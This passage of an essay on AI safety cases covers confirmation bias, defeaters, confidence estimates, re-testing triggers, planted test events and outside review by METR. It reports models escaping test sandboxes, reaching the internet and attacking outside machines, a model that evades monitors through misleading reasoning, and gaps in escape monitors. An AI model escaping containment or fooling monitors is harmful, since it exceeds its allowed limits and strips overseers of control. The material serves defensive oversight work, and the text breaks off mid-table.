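### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the investigation of the Therac-25, thinks the method is at fault as well as its users. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who have to write such an argument tend towards confirmation bias, looking for evidence that supports it and overlooking evidence that doesn't. In a 2014 email to other safety engineers, Leveson added that reviewers have the same bias. QinetiQ's conduct fits that description, but its failure to read the reports was a more basic problem.

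Leveson also objects on practical grounds that no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument a company might invent, and that checking arguments takes a large staff. Norway had about 100 people overseeing 105 offshore oil and gas installations, whereas the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She prefers rules that draw on past accidents. She argues that confirmation bias doesn't arise when a company has to follow a set process, because the company doesn't get to choose which evidence the regulator sees.

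Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the UK's safety-case regulations for offshore oil, defends the method in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a danger, and says this is why the British and Australian systems have a strong regulator challenge each case. He thinks Leveson relies too heavily on Nimrod, a seriously flawed example. He also points out that rules rest on an unproven claim too, that anyone who follows them will be safe. On the engineers' mailing list, Peter Bernard Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is so serious, it doesn't badly affect the people who approve civil aircraft designs.

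Wilkinson's last point is a good one, because a set process determines which steps people take but not how thoroughly they look for hazards. Atomic Energy of Canada carried out a hazard analysis of the Therac-25, as a rule might have required, but left out software errors. Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias is weaker, because it depends on a capable regulator with enough staff. An AI developer that writes a safety case for its own use and reviews it internally lacks that protection.

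Neither side has the data to settle the matter. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call the criticism about confirmation bias credible and the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. This concession is notable because all three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method. They add that most other safety activities also lack good evidence. Preparing a safety case can still be useful even if the finished document is biased. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review that found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify hazards, partly because some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before.

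Hawkins's remedy is for people writing a safety case to stop after each level of the argument and list the challenges to it. Some challenges contradict a claim directly. In his example, a record that a failure has happened before would rebut the claim that it is not possible. Other challenges show only that the evidence doesn't support the claim. The writers can then show that the challenge is mistaken, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument or an operational argument, or monitor the system for signs that the challenge was right.

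The method still depends on how honestly the developers answer challenges. In Hawkins's example, one challenge is that a user might modify the pump. The developers reply that they don't believe there is any credible way to do this, and that their tests show the pump is tamper-proof. This reply itself treats a failure as impossible, and the developers then remove the challenge from the main diagram. Hawkins advises them to keep a record of the challenges they have answered. If a hospital later finds a modified pump, the developers can use the record to find the answer that was wrong.

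### Choosing which assumptions to examine

Even a small safety case depends on dozens of assumptions, and nobody can investigate them all. For the US Army, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method of choosing which assumptions to examine, which Dewar explains in his book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). Planners first list the assumptions behind a plan, including unwritten ones, which they can find by asking why anyone would take each action in the plan. They then ask whether each assumption is load-bearing, meaning that they would have to change the plan significantly if it proved false, and whether it is vulnerable, meaning that plausible events could make it false during the life of the plan.

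The hacking test gives these results:

| Assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|
| The environment has no route to the internet | Yes | Yes, because one wrong setting would open a route |
| The practice machines hold no real data | Yes | Not very, because staff built them from blank disks |
| No real company shares the invented target's name | Only if there is a route to the internet | Yes |
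| Each run finishes within a day | No | Yes |

The third row is hard to judge because planners who take the first row for granted will decide that a shared name doesn't matter. Anthropic's tests with Claude Opus 4.7 combined the two faults. Planners should therefore ask which other assumptions would start to matter if one that the safety case depends on failed.

Dewar attaches three things to an assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable. A signpost is an event or measurement that would show the assumption is failing. For the first row, it could be any outgoing connection from the test machines. A shaping action helps keep the assumption true, such as blocking all outgoing traffic by default. A hedging action prepares in case the assumption is false anyway, such as installing a monitor that can stop the run. The planners take both kinds of action without waiting for a signpost.

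Someone who thinks a failure is impossible will answer "no" to the question about vulnerability, and the assumption will then get no signpost or hedge. So the people who built the environment shouldn't be the only ones to answer that question. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends bringing in outsiders whose explicit task is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning.

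### Defeaters and what remains unanswered

Once planners have identified a claim the safety case depends on, they need to know what could be wrong with it. Eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from the idea that people become more confident in a claim by eliminating reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. A defeater can cast doubt on the claim itself, the evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim.

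Suppose the evidence for "no route to the internet" is that an engineer tried to open an outside website from a test machine and failed. Each kind of defeater then has an obvious example:

- **Against the claim:** in an earlier run, a model in the same environment reached an outside address.
- **Against the evidence:** the engineer tested a different copy of the environment from the one the model will use.
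- **Against the step:** the machine has no direct connection, but it can use a shared service that does.

The third describes OpenAI's package service, which no number of website tests would have exposed.

Goodenough and colleagues report confidence as a count, such as two defeaters eliminated out of three. The count isn't a probability, since the remaining defeater may be more serious than the other two together. It is useful because it shows the reader that one remains. But it can't include a defeater that nobody thought of, so a full score may only mean that the search for defeaters was short.

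Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, has a more demanding goal, which *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) calls "indefeasible confidence". This means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. People writing a safety case should first check that the argument is logically sound, and attach probabilities only if it is. Throughout, they should look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and record how they resolved each one so that they don't repeat the work and reviewers can follow it.

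Some doubts will remain. For example, nobody can show that a package service contains no undiscovered flaw. In Assurance 2.0, a doubt like this becomes a residual doubt, and someone has to assess, report and accept the risk. An outsider who later reads the record can tell that the developer knew of the risk and accepted it.

A resolved defeater can come back, because the answer to it can have defeaters too. The engineer might answer the first defeater by showing that the earlier connection came from a machine that staff have since removed. If another machine then makes the same kind of connection, that answer fails and the original doubt returns.

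### Putting numbers on confidence

Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in an AI safety case. They used a fragment of Goemans and colleagues' template for arguing that a model lacks the skill to make cyberattacks worse. The fragment had only seven parts, all of which had to be true.

They used two methods from Assurance 2.0. One multiplies the probabilities that the parts are true, which assumes that errors in them are independent. The other adds up the doubts. If each of seven parts has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can't be more than 7%, whether or not the errors are independent. By either method, a reader who wants 95% confidence in the whole fragment needs about 99.3% confidence in each part:

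0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

At that level, only about 1 in 140 such judgements could be wrong. With 90% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole would be 48% if the probabilities are multiplied, and could be as low as 30% if the doubts are added. Barrett, Fox and colleagues think 99.3% would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and they expect a complete safety case to be harder still. A case with 50 parts would need about 99.9% confidence in each.

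Confidence in a claim depends on how the arguments for it are structured. If two independent arguments support a claim and each is 90% likely to be sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is sound. Barrett, Fox and colleagues likewise suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help.

To estimate the probabilities, the paper proposes a version of the Delphi method, in which experts usually make separate estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. This version replaces the experts with language models so that other people can repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning. The numbers can still be wrong, and similar models may share a mistaken belief. The paper reports that confidence was hard to quantify and that the process was more useful than the numbers, because it led to improvements in the safety case.

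They also distinguish the strength of a claim from how much confidence in it is justified. A developer can claim that a system poses no cyber risk, or that the chance of harm above a stated size is below a stated figure. The second claim is weaker, but the developer may be able to support it much better. The same choice arises in the hacking test. Suppose the team is 95% confident that there is no route to the internet, and 90% confident that a separate monitor would stop the run if there were one. If these doubts are independent, the chance that both protections fail is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. The team can then be 99.5% confident that either there is no route or the monitor will stop the run. The safety case should make this weaker claim, because outsiders' safety depends on it.

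Barrett, Fox and colleagues also suggest ordering defeaters by how likely each is to be right, how much damage it would do to the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. Suppose the team sees a 2% chance that someone left a direct connection open, which would take an hour to check, and a 5% chance that the package service offers a way out, which would take 40 hours. It makes sense to check the direct connection first, because that could remove 2 percentage points of doubt in an hour, while checking the package service could remove only about an eighth of a point per hour. But the 5% doubt about the package service would remain, so the team would still have reason to check it even if the direct connection turned out to be closed.

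### What reviewers found in AI safety cases

Six outside reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to assess Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. They spent about a day a week on it for three months. In their 2026 review, Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly, which let them find the weak points.

DeepMind argued that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. One weak point was that this argument relied partly on a claim of impossibility, that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind labelled the support for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

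They then looked for counter-examples. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases people under ordinary oversight caused enormous damage by accident, without hiding anything. A scheming AI would need some stealth, because it would have to make a harmful change look innocent. The examples therefore refute the claim that such damage "cannot" happen without stealth, though they don't show how much stealth an AI would need. But DeepMind's argument depended on an AI needing a lot of stealth, and the review left little support for that.

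The reviewers also found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in actual use. DeepMind did not define severe harm or specify whether "the model" included its tools and memory. Its argument covered "internal deployment", which might have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. DeepMind listed some defeaters itself, but it did not estimate the risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

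The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a decision to deploy, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or meant it as research. If it was research, some of the gaps matter less. The review isn't an independent test of Assurance 2.0, since Bloomfield is one of its authors. AI models also change so quickly that the subject of a three-month review could be out of date before the review ends.

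Feakins and colleagues reviewed AI safety cases and found a similar problem in the template by Goemans and colleagues. The template attaches evidence directly to the claim that the AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks", without an argument for why the evidence is enough. Goemans and colleagues were more careful in their text, but someone who reads only the diagram will see an absolute claim and a reference to evidence.

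More broadly, they complain that AI developers write safety cases too late. A developer tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming and argues that it is safe to release. Aircraft makers also test their aircraft, but they argue mainly from the engineering decisions they made during development. By that standard, a failed attempt to reach the internet is only part of the evidence that an environment is sealed. The developer should also be able to explain which design decisions closed each route to the internet, and who would have to approve opening one.

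Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, draws a different conclusion from similar faults. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides want the evidence, but they disagree about whether writing an argument for safety helps people see it clearly. A list of open defeaters should reduce the danger that worries Greenblatt, because whoever writes the safety case has to write down what evidence is missing.

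### A record for one claim

A developer can use these methods together to fill in a record of a single claim. In the invented example below, the developer has moved "no route to the internet" out of the context notes and made it a sub-claim.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Claim | The evaluation environment has no route to the internet |
| Ground | Design: the network blocks all outgoing traffic except the link to the model |
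| Owner | The developer's head of evaluation infrastructure |
| Evidence | An engineer inspected the settings of the running environment, and attempts to connect to outside addresses from it failed |
| Date and scope | 1 December 2026, for this configuration, model version and set of tools |
| Defeaters resolved | "The engineer tested the wrong copy": a colleague repeated the test on the machines the model will use |
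| Defeaters still open | The shared package service may have a flaw that gives the model a way out |
| What depends on the claim | Running without filters; leaving runs unattended overnight; not checking whether invented company names are real |
| Protection if the claim is false | A monitor on separate equipment stops the run if anything connects to an outside address; the prompt forbids the model to touch any machine not on a list |

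The reason for believing a claim determines what evidence the claim needs. If the reason were "our supplier told us", the first missing piece of evidence would be an inspection by the developer. In its tests with Irregular, Anthropic had no check of its own to list as evidence.

The owner should be one person at the organisation that relies on the claim. A supplier can provide evidence, but it may not know that the developer has turned off the filters because of that evidence. The record lists the decisions that depend on the claim, so the owner knows which ones to reverse when the claim comes into doubt. The date and scope matter for the same reason. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a safety case that allows for one year of expected improvements in how people use a model, after which the developer must prepare a new safety case.

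The last row is the hardest to fill in honestly, because a protection belongs there only if it would still work when the claim is false. Suppose the monitor watches the one connection engineers know about. If the model gets out through another, the monitor will miss it, and the same mistake will have defeated both layers. The package service raises this problem because a connection it makes on the model's behalf may look like ordinary traffic. The owner should either extend the monitor to the service or write that no protection remains on that path.

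The claim is also too strong while the package service is still in doubt. The owner could remove the defeater by taking the service away and giving the model the packages it needs in advance. If the test can't run that way, the claim should be weakened to "we know of no route to the internet", and someone with the authority to stop the test should decide whether to accept the remaining doubt.

Records like this take time to write and can turn into the kind of paperwork that Haddon-Cave criticised. A developer that fills one in for every assumption will produce hundreds of pages that nobody reads, so it should keep them for the few claims the safety case depends on most. It also needs a rule that an open defeater stops the test until someone either resolves it or puts their name to accepting the risk. Without that rule, the developer can keep an accurate record and run the test anyway, much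 as the Nimrod's customer signed while the fire hazard was still marked "open" in the log.

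## How to re-test a claim after it has been accepted

The record for "no route to the internet" had a date because an inspection shows only the state of the network on that day. If an engineer updates the package service two days later and the update opens a route to the internet, the claim becomes false but the record stays the same. The next team to use the environment will see an accepted claim with good evidence behind it and will have no reason to check it again.

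A re-test trigger is an event, measurement or date that requires someone to examine an accepted claim again. The owner of this claim could use all three by re-testing it whenever anyone changes the package service, whenever a monitor detects a connection to an outside address, and on the first of every month. A change to the service would trigger the earliest re-test, but only if the engineer reported it. The monitor could reveal an unreported change, though perhaps only after a model had escaped. The monthly test doesn't depend on a report or an alarm, but the claim might have been false for weeks by then.

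### Changes and dates

Safety standards in other industries already call for another review after a change. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* quotes one that calls for comparing any change in how a system is deployed with the assumptions in its safety case, but adds that such standards give little advice on how to do this. One change can force many others elsewhere in the case, and people struggle to trace them through badly organised documents.

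Software can do some of the tracing. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) attaches an estimated cost of new evidence to each claim that a change reopens. Engineers use that estimate and the claim's importance to safety to decide what to redo first and whether they need a proof, a simulation or a manual review. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao ties each claim to a digital fingerprint of the exact model or dataset it describes. If anyone alters the file, the fingerprint no longer matches, and an automatic rule can block the release. Zhao has demonstrated this with a prototype and a single case study.

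A fingerprint helps only if it covers everything the claim depends on. The claim "no route to the internet" depends on the network settings and the package service as well as the model. Many AI products also run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. OpenAI says that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, none of which would look like a reason to re-test.

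A fixed date covers the changes that nobody noticed. Suppose a claim is equally likely to become false on any day, the team tests it every T days, and each test has a chance d of detecting that it is false. On average, the claim then stays false and undetected for

T × (1/d − 1/2) days

A monthly test that always works leaves an average gap of 15 days between a fault appearing and the test finding it. If the test works only half the time, the gap grows to 45 days, but running that test weekly cuts it to about 10. The formula assumes that each test has a fresh chance of finding the fault. If the test never checks the place where the fault is, the chance of detection, d, is zero and no schedule will help. Japan's ten-yearly reviews of nuclear safety had this problem.

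### Leading indicators based on assumptions

To use a measurement as a trigger, someone has to choose what to measure. Measuring everything doesn't solve the problem. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) reports that NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month on the space shuttle programme just before it lost Columbia, and that none of them helped to predict the loss.

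Leveson proposes starting from the assumptions that engineers made when they judged the system safe. Her leading indicators are warning signs that one of these assumptions has failed or become dangerously weak. She borrows the term "signpost" from Dewar's planning method but uses it more narrowly, for a change that planners can foresee and prepare a response to. To catch changes that nobody foresaw, managers have to keep asking whether each assumption still holds, which she calls assumption checking. In AI testing, the arrival of a new model would be a signpost, while searching network logs for unexpected connections would be assumption checking.

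Planners usually leave out failures that seem too unlikely. Leveson asks instead whether an assumption could fail during the system's lifetime. If it could, planners should consider monitoring it, although they needn't pay for expensive protection. She distrusts probabilities because they have often been badly wrong. For the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787, the assumed rate of trouble was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. At the assumed rate, the chance of two or more events in that time was about 1 in 74,000, so the second event was ample reason to reopen the estimate.

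With Leveson's question, a team can't dismiss a failure by assigning it a very low probability, but it can still answer "impossible", as it can with Dewar's question about vulnerability. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, many people in the industry believed that blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency, never failed. Leveson notes that ineffective ones had already contributed to several serious accidents. So someone has to check each answer of "impossible" against the accident record. Leveson allows planners to treat some events, such as a meteorite hitting an aircraft, as impossible for practical purposes, but she wants them to notice if that changes.

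Indicators are also useless if nobody acts on them. In 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic gas in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. An audit two years earlier had reported many of the faults, but the company did not make sure anyone fixed them. When the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, it also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, and so lost its early warning. Leveson therefore wants every indicator to have an assigned action and a management process that makes people carry it out. The Bhopal alarm also suggests that AI developers should require anyone who changes an alarm's threshold to re-test the claims that depend on that alarm.

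### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires companies to use safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped write the standard, and his colleague Aaron Kane gave a stricter definition of these indicators in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). Under their definition, an indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to correct its safety case. A figure such as "this camera misses 1% of pedestrians" is not an indicator by itself, because other sensors may detect the pedestrians the camera misses.

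The right threshold for reopening a claim depends on the claim. Koopman and Kane give the example of a company that allows for one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. One incident doesn't show that the allowance was wrong, so analysts have to look at the whole fleet. If the fleet drives 100 million kilometres and the true rate equals the allowed rate, there is a 63% chance of at least one incident but only a 2% chance of four or more. Four incidents would therefore be a good reason to reopen the claim. For the claim "no route to the internet", the threshold is one outside connection, because that proves the claim false.

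*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a company must do for these indicators to keep a safety case valid. The company needs leading indicators, such as a count of unexpected fail-safe activations, as well as lagging ones, which count harm that has already happened. Its operations, safety and product development teams need clear responsibilities for analysing each violation and finding its cause. Depending on how much the risk has risen, the company might slow its vehicles, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the whole fleet. An AI developer could similarly reduce the number of runs, disconnect a suspect service or stop all its evaluations.

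Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that a claim can be false while its indicator still looks fine, and that a large safety case contains too many claims to measure them all. They suggest additional indicators to check the first set. One would flag any loss that occurred without an earlier warning from a lower-level indicator. This comes too late to prevent that loss, but it shows the team where it needs another measurement.

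### Dynamic safety cases

Feakins and colleagues point out that in other industries, a safety case covers a system from early development until its retirement. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed keeping the case up to date by linking the monitoring of a working system to the argument for its safety, so that people revise the argument when the measurements no longer support it.

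In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) of NASA's Ames Research Center discuss what they call practical drift, which closely resembles the drift Rasmussen described. Operators relax protections a little at a time, and a lack of accidents hides the growing risk.

Denney and Pai give the example of an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer itself along a runway. Its designers might accept one departure from the side of the runway per million taxi operations, but the airline would need a very long time to measure that rate. Denney and Pai therefore also count how often each protection fails, such as when the camera system should have disengaged but didn't. If the operators delay disengagement to clear runways faster, this count can rise long before any aircraft leaves the runway.

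Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, give a simple rule for updating the risk. Suppose the designers expect an event m times in N missions. In the next k missions they tolerate up to k × m/N events, rounded to the nearest whole number. If they see a larger number, x, they revise their estimate of the event's probability to

(m + x) ÷ (N + k)

For example, if a team expects 2 events in 1,000 missions, it tolerates 1 in the next 500. If 4 occur, the estimate doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%.

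This threshold is very sensitive, because even if the original estimate is right, there is about a 26% chance of 2 or more events in those 500 missions. That false-alarm rate is acceptable if a violation only means a new calculation, but not if it grounds the aircraft. The revised estimate also raises the number of events allowed in the next 500 missions from 1 to 2, so a team that looked only at these thresholds could get used to failures, much as NASA got used to eroded O-rings.

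Denney and colleagues prevent this by also setting a fixed limit on the overall risk. If the risk has risen but is still below the limit, the team can either improve the protections or accept the increase. If it is above the limit, operation should stop until the team reassesses the risk and redesigns the system. Their method can also reveal a danger that nobody listed. If every protection works as well as expected but the risk of an accident still rises, they conclude that the design is incomplete.

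In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a dynamic safety case for advanced AI models, combining UL 4600's indicators with safety arguments that software can partly check. They applied it to an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. An indicator for such an argument could measure the model's performance on a simulated network, with its first complete attack as the threshold. If the model reached that threshold, the software would show which claims had lost their support, but people would still have to decide whether to restrict the model or add safeguards.

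Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, find that these methods are still rarely used in practice. Buhl and colleagues say more research is needed on when and how AI developers should update a safety case after release. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that AI agents, their tools and their prompts may change too quickly for people to maintain a safety case by hand.

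### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

After incidents during testing, Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside partners, then resumed them under new rules. Partners must now re-test the environment's isolation for every new evaluation. They have to verify that its only outside connection is to the model. They should also let the model look for weaknesses, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the environment has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox.

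Anthropic wants partners to re-test the claim at length, because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs, and a handful of failed escape attempts would provide little evidence about that many.

Partners also have to confirm that each task can be solved, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside its limits. They also have to phrase those limits as instructions, which still apply if someone leaves a connection open. This leaves one less claim to keep testing, but it doesn't close the connection.

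Anthropic also re-tested its own environments by running automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. It found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox software to reach forbidden resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The search was worthwhile even though it found no new incident, because people had been using these environments without knowing about the faults.

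OpenAI now writes that it is "not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once". An invariant is a condition that must always hold, such as "no test machine can reach the internet". OpenAI plans to have its own models continually try to break these guarantees. It is also adding tripwires and automated probers, which regularly test whether the controls still work. A tripwire is a decoy, such as a fake password, that no legitimate program would use, so any attempt to use it means something is wrong.

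OpenAI lists all of this under the heading "Changes made", but its wording shows that much of the work was unfinished when it published its report in August.

| Measure | Status in August 2026 | Published evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's live monitor for escape attempts | In use | Replays of past incidents |
| Anthropic's rules for partners | In use | None yet |
| OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning in training and evaluations | In use and expanding | OpenAI's estimate that it would have raised the alarm before the break-in |
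| Regular attacks on OpenAI's environments by its own models | Tools in development, first assessments under way | None yet |
| OpenAI's tripwires and automated probers | Being added | None yet |
| Ending an OpenAI evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alarm | In development | None yet |

The evidence in the table comes from incidents that the companies already knew about when they tested their monitors, so it shows that the monitors can recognise a failure of the same kind but gives little indication of whether they would recognise a new kind. For the partner rules, the most useful evidence would be the number of open connections that partners find before a test begins. If they never find one, either the environments have none or the check doesn't work, and a developer could tell which by opening a connection on purpose and seeing whether the partners find it.

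### The April freeze

Before any of these incidents came to light, Anthropic had carried out a much broader re-test covering training environments, which are tasks that a model practises on and gets rewarded for completing. By spring 2026 the company was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. It also discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning. Anthropic works hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which would make the monitors that read the reasoning less useful.

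Anthropic traced the mistake to several misconfigurations and realised that the underlying code had other problems. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It wrote a specification that every environment had to meet and rebuilt its review process, rather than repairing only the faulty settings. The people responsible for the environments used the pause to test and fix them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using, for faults ranging from rewarding cheating to containing tasks that didn't work. Each one had to pass the new review before returning to training.

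A narrower re-test would have taken less work, but it would probably have missed many of these faults because they were unrelated to the original mistake. Re-certifying everything makes most sense when an error shows that the process for accepting claims is unreliable, because every claim accepted that way is then in doubt, including those nobody has complained about.

To find out how much harm bad environments can do, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments it had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. The experiment shows that faults in environments matter for safety as well as for the quality of training. But because it used a high concentration of bad environments, it doesn't show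 what a few of them would do among thousands of good ones.

Reviewers weakened the result by dismissing some of the monitors' correct flags as false alarms. Suppose 100 environments are flawed, the monitors flag 90 of them, and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of those flags. The company then repairs 72 and leaves 28 in use. The monitors missed 10 of those 28 and the reviewers dismissed the other 18, so better reviewing would help more than a better monitor. Besides tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, Anthropic could require a second person to agree to each dismissal, or re-examine a random sample of them.

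### Planted test events

Since around 2000, many airports have used software called threat image projection to test whether screeners would notice a rare threat. It occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which images are altered and has to report anything suspicious. The software then reveals whether the threat was planted, and the airport can calculate how many planted threats each screener detects.

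Planting images also makes targets more common and gives screeners immediate feedback, the combination that helped in Wolfe's laboratory experiments. Real bombs are too rare for anyone to easily confirm that planted images help screeners find them.

A good score on planted images shows only that a screener recognises threats on a screen. Undercover tests cover the whole checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons and explosives past US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. One investigator set off an alarm, but the officer who searched him missed a fake bomb taped to his back. Reading X-ray images better would not have stopped him. OpenAI had a similar failure on 27 June, when its monitoring tool raised a correct alarm but staff let the run continue.

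An AI developer can run both types of test. It can slip a transcript of a simulated escape among the real ones that reviewers read, to see whether they notice it. It can also have an engineer make a harmless outside connection from a test environment without warning the people on call, to see whether the monitor raises an alarm, whether anyone stops the run and how long that takes. Anthropic's study of permission prompts worked in much the same way.

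The developer can use planted events to estimate s, the share of failures that somebody would notice. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted escapes. The best estimate of s is then 0.6, but with so few tests the true value could be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.81. If s is 0.6, a thousand runs with no reported escape would lower the earlier team's 5% doubt about its sandbox to 2.8%, compared with 1.9% if the team noticed every failure. Even if the reviewers caught all 20, they might miss up to about 14% of escapes.

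Staff who know that some alarms are tests may assume that a real alarm is one too, so the safest rule is to stop the run first and find out afterwards whether a planted event set off the alarm. Somebody outside the response team has to know about each planted event, so that the company doesn't spend days investigating its own test. The planted events should also resemble real failures, including ones the monitor's designers did not anticipate. Otherwise, a high score will show only that the monitor works on the cases it was built for.

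### When a re-test misleads

Repeating a test does little good if the test relies on the same mistaken belief as the claim. For example, trying to open an outside website every day would not reveal that a system can reach the internet through its package service. Whoever designs the re-test should therefore start from the ways the claim could be false, and should preferably not be the person who collected the original evidence.

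Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when it tested whether its newer models would repeat the Mythos 5 incident. It built a simulated copy of the scenario, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the result applies to real systems. The copy is useful for comparing models, but it can't show that a model would stop if the systems were real.

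Re-testing can also produce too many false alarms. Suppose a developer re-tests 200 claims every week, and each test has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a failure. The staff will receive about 104 false alarms a year. If only one real failure occurs in that time, they will soon learn to assume that alarms are false, as the Therac-25 operators did. Alerting staff only after a second, independent test of equal accuracy also fails would cut the false alarms to about one a year. But staff would then not be alerted to any real failure that the second test missed, so for the few claims on which outsiders' safety depends, one failed test should be enough to alert someone.

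Monitors can also be wrong without anyone noticing. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, a model's mistaken reasoning misled a monitor. A developer that uses one AI model to watch another should re-test the monitor whenever either model changes. The tests should include planted cases in which the watched model gives a plausible but false explanation.

Once a re-test is triggered, the owner should also suspend the decisions listed in the claim's record until somebody has tested the claim again, because the old evidence may no longer apply. People will be tempted to let the old claim stand in the meantime, since production may depend on the system. A two-day re-test would slow work for two days, but if the developer carries on as before and the claim turns out to be false, a model could have an open connection for that time.

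## Who checks the claims from outside

Re-testing a claim takes its owner's time, while much of the harm from a false claim falls on other people. This can distort even an honest calculation. In the earlier example, a $1,000 monitor with an even chance of preventing a $10 million loss was worth buying if the chance of escape was above 1 in 5,000. If other companies would bear nine-tenths of the loss and the developer counts only its own share, the break-even chance rises to 1 in 500. A developer that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 would then not buy the monitor, although it would prevent an expected $5,000 in losses across all the companies.

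Owners also tend to look for faults where they already expect them. Outsiders start with different beliefs, and working with them can help even before they examine anything. Anthropic missed its January incident in its own search, then found it while collecting transcripts for METR.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's written safety arguments. One included the claim that Claude Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR (2025) objected that the claim didn't specify which tasks it covered, and thought the claim did not apply to simple reasoning about misaligned goals. The academic reviewers of DeepMind's argument about scheming found similar gaps.

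In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but called several supporting claims weak. Its confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By then, an early version of the model had broken into an outsider's machine during a test, and nobody knew. METR's statement was accurate because it concerned public use, but a reviewer who relies on a clean record also relies on the company to have noticed its failures.

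In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. In its review of the next report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Crossing such a threshold triggers retesting, so a company that wants to keep working has a reason to delay concluding that it has crossed one.

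### METR's terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

Reviewers' findings depend on what the company shows them and how long they have. The company can also limit what the public learns by restricting what reviewers publish. METR has worked under several sets of terms.

| | OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | Anthropic: four testing incidents | Anthropic: AI's effect on its research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Over a thousand unredacted transcripts; answers from staff | Transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents; staff may share confidential information | Similar to an employee's |
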